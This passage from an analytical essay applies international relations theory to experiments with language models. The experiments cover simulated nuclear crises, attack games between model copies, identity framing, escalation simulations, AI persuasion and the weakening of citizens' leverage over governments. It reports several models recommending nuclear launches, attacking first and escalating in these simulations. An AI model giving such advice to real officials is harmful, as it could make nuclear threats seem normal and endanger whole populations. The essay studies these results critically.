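The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. Moral cost or the loss of millions of lives often came up in its Japanese reasoning, although neither was in the question. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the bomb may explain this. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for people and things that survived an atomic bombing, including pianos and streetcars.

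This is some evidence that a norm can reach an AI system through a language, as a constructivist might expect. But no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and French also reduced Claude Sonnet's rate to zero when victory was certain, although France has no comparable history. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs in every language. Telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its rate from 40 to 93 per cent, so an instruction that didn't mention values had as large an effect as the change of language.

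The norm could also be lost when a model reasons in one language and answers in another. If a Japanese ministry used a model that reasoned in English, the advice might reflect English-language writing about nuclear strategy even though the ministry read it in Japanese. This inference rests on one model's behaviour in a board game, and nobody has tested it in a ministry.

### Does talk prevent war between models?

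*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied how structure and talk affect conflict. In each period, models chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma.

The basic game had two players, who did not know how many periods it would last. Chupilkin changed one thing at a time, by adding a third player, telling the players that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. Each version had 80 games, 20 for each of four models, and each model played only against copies of itself. The table's rates for individual models follow from the averages and differences he reports.

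| Games that ended in war | Basic game | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Exchanging messages reduced war, although the payoffs stayed the same and nobody could enforce a promise. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that either side announce an attack one period in advance, which would have removed the fear of a surprise attack. Chupilkin thinks messages like this helped the models build trust.

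The timing of the wars casts doubt on this explanation. Players could read one another's messages only from the second period, but 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first. In the basic game, 51 wars began in the first period, so the difference between the two versions arose almost entirely before any player had read a message. Of the 29 basic games with no war in the first period, 28 stayed peaceful without messages.

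The prospect of talking seems to have mattered more than anything the players said. This partly supports Wendt, because the models acted differently when they understood the same payoffs differently. A simpler possible explanation is that mentioning a message channel in the instructions suggested a game about cooperation. A version in which players expected to send messages but could not would help separate these explanations.

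The effect of a third player is also smaller than it looks, because each extra player is another possible attacker. If each model were as likely to attack in a three-player game as in a two-player game, and the players chose independently, the average war rate would rise from 65 to about 71 per cent. The remaining ten points or so of the increase suggest that the models became more likely to attack. Most of those ten points came from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game.

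Knowing when the game would end had the strongest effect. Every version stopped after ten periods at most, so only what the players knew had changed. A player that knows which period is last has no reason to hold back in that period, so it has less reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the start. A rationalist would expect this from any player with these payoffs, whatever its identity. The models often gave the same reasoning in the text they wrote.

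Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 behaved very differently in the basic game, although they faced the same structure. But Chupilkin did not vary the players' identity or culture. No player learned that the other was a friend, and no two players had a history before the game began, so his results cannot settle the dispute between Waltz and Wendt.

### What if the other side is a friend?

The closest test of Wendt's claim about identity comes from Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*. They had a language model turn a single-round prisoner's dilemma into thousands of short stories about politics, business, sport and social life. The other side was an ally, an enemy or a neutral acquaintance. GPT-4o cooperated in 72 per cent of the stories about allies, 61 per cent about neutral acquaintances and 44 per cent about enemies. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.3 were 54, 49 and 40 per cent.

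Egoists should never cooperate in a single round, but these models often did, even with enemies. How often they cooperated depended on the relationship, much as in Wendt's comparison of British and North Korean warheads.

However, the stories may have differed in other ways. They described the payoffs in words, and a story about allies may make cooperation sound more rewarding than one about enemies does. GPT-4o's cooperation also depended on the setting, falling from 98 to 37 per cent when the stories about allies in the fifth century moved from the real world to an imaginary one. Neutral acquaintances are not rivals in Wendt's sense, and a single round cannot show how two strangers become friends or enemies.

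Other simulations have given states different aims. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight nations, describing some as satisfied with the existing order and others as wanting to change it. Most of the models they tested escalated, and a few simulations ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warn that details of the instructions probably affected the results.

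Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, simulated the dispute over Greenland with eight models in six roles, including the United States, Denmark and Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. When the instructions stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation fell almost to its ordinary level. This is weak evidence that norms restrain AI systems, because a model may simply follow whatever its instructions emphasise. Adl and Williams also ran out of money before finishing the planned simulations.

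A fuller test, which none of these experiments ran, would compare two pairs of AI-run states with the same forces and payoffs but different histories. One pair would have a history of kept promises, and the other a history of broken ones. The test would then raise the reward for attack and record whether the first pair held back longer.

### From a simulated adviser to a real government

In these games, a model usually plays a whole state. In a real state, decisions pass through many people, and some of them can refuse. On 27 October 1962, by one account, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, though historians dispute the details. Payne's games had no such officer on either side. The models also faced no real deaths and had no real allies to lose. Chupilkin says that his results are not direct evidence about how states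 would behave.

Governments have not proposed letting a language model decide on nuclear war, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of that decision. But defence ministries are starting to use language models, which can influence the assessments and options that reach a leader. Jensen and colleagues worry that models that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal.

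Whether AI systems weaken these restraints depends on how officials use their advice. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller, who study AI in decisions to go to war, warn that people may defer to a machine, as Liao warned about Chinese commanders. But an official who sees a model's answer change from one run to the next may learn to ignore it. Jensen and colleagues measured only what models recommend, and they leave what people do after reading the recommendations to future research.

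Norms could also spread differently if many states used the same few models. Wendt's cultural selection works through imitation, which usually takes years. If many foreign ministries relied on the same model, one update could make the advice they receive more cautious or more aggressive all at once. Governments could instead choose models that suit the views they already hold, and the models would then reinforce existing enmities. Both possibilities are inferences, and the experiments so far do not show which is more likely.

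### Could AI make citizens more hostile to other nations?

In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" that AI had persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and had been nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. In an earlier study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that techniques that made language models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

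These results do not concern hostility between nations. A person may change her mind about a tax or give money to a charity without coming to see a foreign country as an enemy. Views of a long-standing enemy may also be harder to change than opinions on subjects people rarely think about.

Research on national bias examines what models write or recommend. Jensen and colleagues cite a study based on UN Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) looks for regional bias in models' military decisions. Adl and Williams report that Chinese models weighed power differently from Western ones when playing the role of the United States. But in the nuclear benchmark, the two models most inclined towards nuclear options and the one least inclined all came from Chinese developers, so a model's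 country of origin does not reliably predict its advice.

Bias may also be hard to remove. Adl and Williams cite a study by Salnikov and colleagues that found that telling a model to be unbiased could increase its geopolitical bias. None of this work measured whether people who used a biased model became more hostile to another nation. That would require tracking the same people's views of a foreign country before and after months of ordinary use of the model.

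The link between media and national hostility is better documented for radio. A 2014 study by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues compared Croatian villages near the Serbian border. Those with good reception of Serbian public radio gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalists and had more anti-Serb graffiti than similar villages without it. The broadcasts were meant for listeners in Serbia, so broadcasts can increase hostility among people the broadcasters weren't trying to persuade.

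AI could do something similar if Chinese and American citizens each relied on models that repeated their own government's account of the other. People would then hear the race narrative in private conversations with a model as well as in speeches. But a model can also explain the other country's view to someone who would never read its newspapers. Which effect is larger probably depends on who trains the models and what users ask them, and no experiment has yet compared the two effects.

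### Would governments that need their citizens less be freer to fight?

AI systems could also weaken the restraints on states without anyone changing their mind. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fill armies. Citizens can therefore put pressure on a government by refusing. If AI systems did most of this work, people could keep the right to vote and still lose much of their influence over the government.

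Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people's control over their own societies. Extending that concern to war between states is an inference, but it has a long history. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens would hesitate to approve a war because they would have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. Rendall's view that democratic politics now favours restraint rests on a similar idea. Both arguments assume that a government has to care about what its citizens lose.

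An invented example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose that in a war a government would gain 10 and lose 3, while its citizens would lose 12. If the government counts a share *k* of its citizens' losses as its own, it benefits from the war when 10 is greater than 3 + 12*k*, that is, when *k* is below about 0.58. A government that needs its citizens as soldiers and taxpayers may have a *k* close to 1. If machines replace citizens in those roles, *k* could fall below 0.58 even though the war would be just as destructive.

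There is good evidence that personal risk turns people against a war. In December 1969 the United States held a lottery by date of birth to decide which young men it would draft first. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker found that men whose birth dates made them likely to be drafted became more opposed to the Vietnam War than men with safer dates. Because the lottery assigned the risk at random, earlier political views cannot explain the difference.

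Russia shows the strength and the limits of this restraint. When Putin called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. For the next few years he relied mainly on large payments to volunteers instead of a second call-up on that scale. His need for soldiers made him more careful about whom he sent to fight, but it did not end the war in Ukraine. A government with enough autonomous weapons would not have had to choose between paying volunteers and calling up more reservists.

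Oil states offer a rough comparison, because a government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that such states have, on average, taken part in armed disputes more often than other states. But the difference came largely from those with revolutionary governments, such as Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi. Kuwait also depends on oil revenue and has not tried to conquer another state. Depending less on taxpayers seems to let leaders act on the aims they already have, which is closer to Wendt's view than to the claim that all unrestrained states become aggressive.

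Competition could still push states to stop depending on their citizens. If automating its army and economy made one state stronger, others would have reason to do the same, even if their leaders preferred to depend on voters. Waltz called this process socialization, and here it would remove a domestic source of restraint in one state after another.

The same change could also weaken nationalism, which is one source of enmity between states. A government that no longer needed willing conscripts and taxpayers would have less reason to encourage it, though it might still do so to stay popular. Such a government is mostly hypothetical so far. Russia and Ukraine both use drones on an enormous scale, and both still need large numbers of soldiers.
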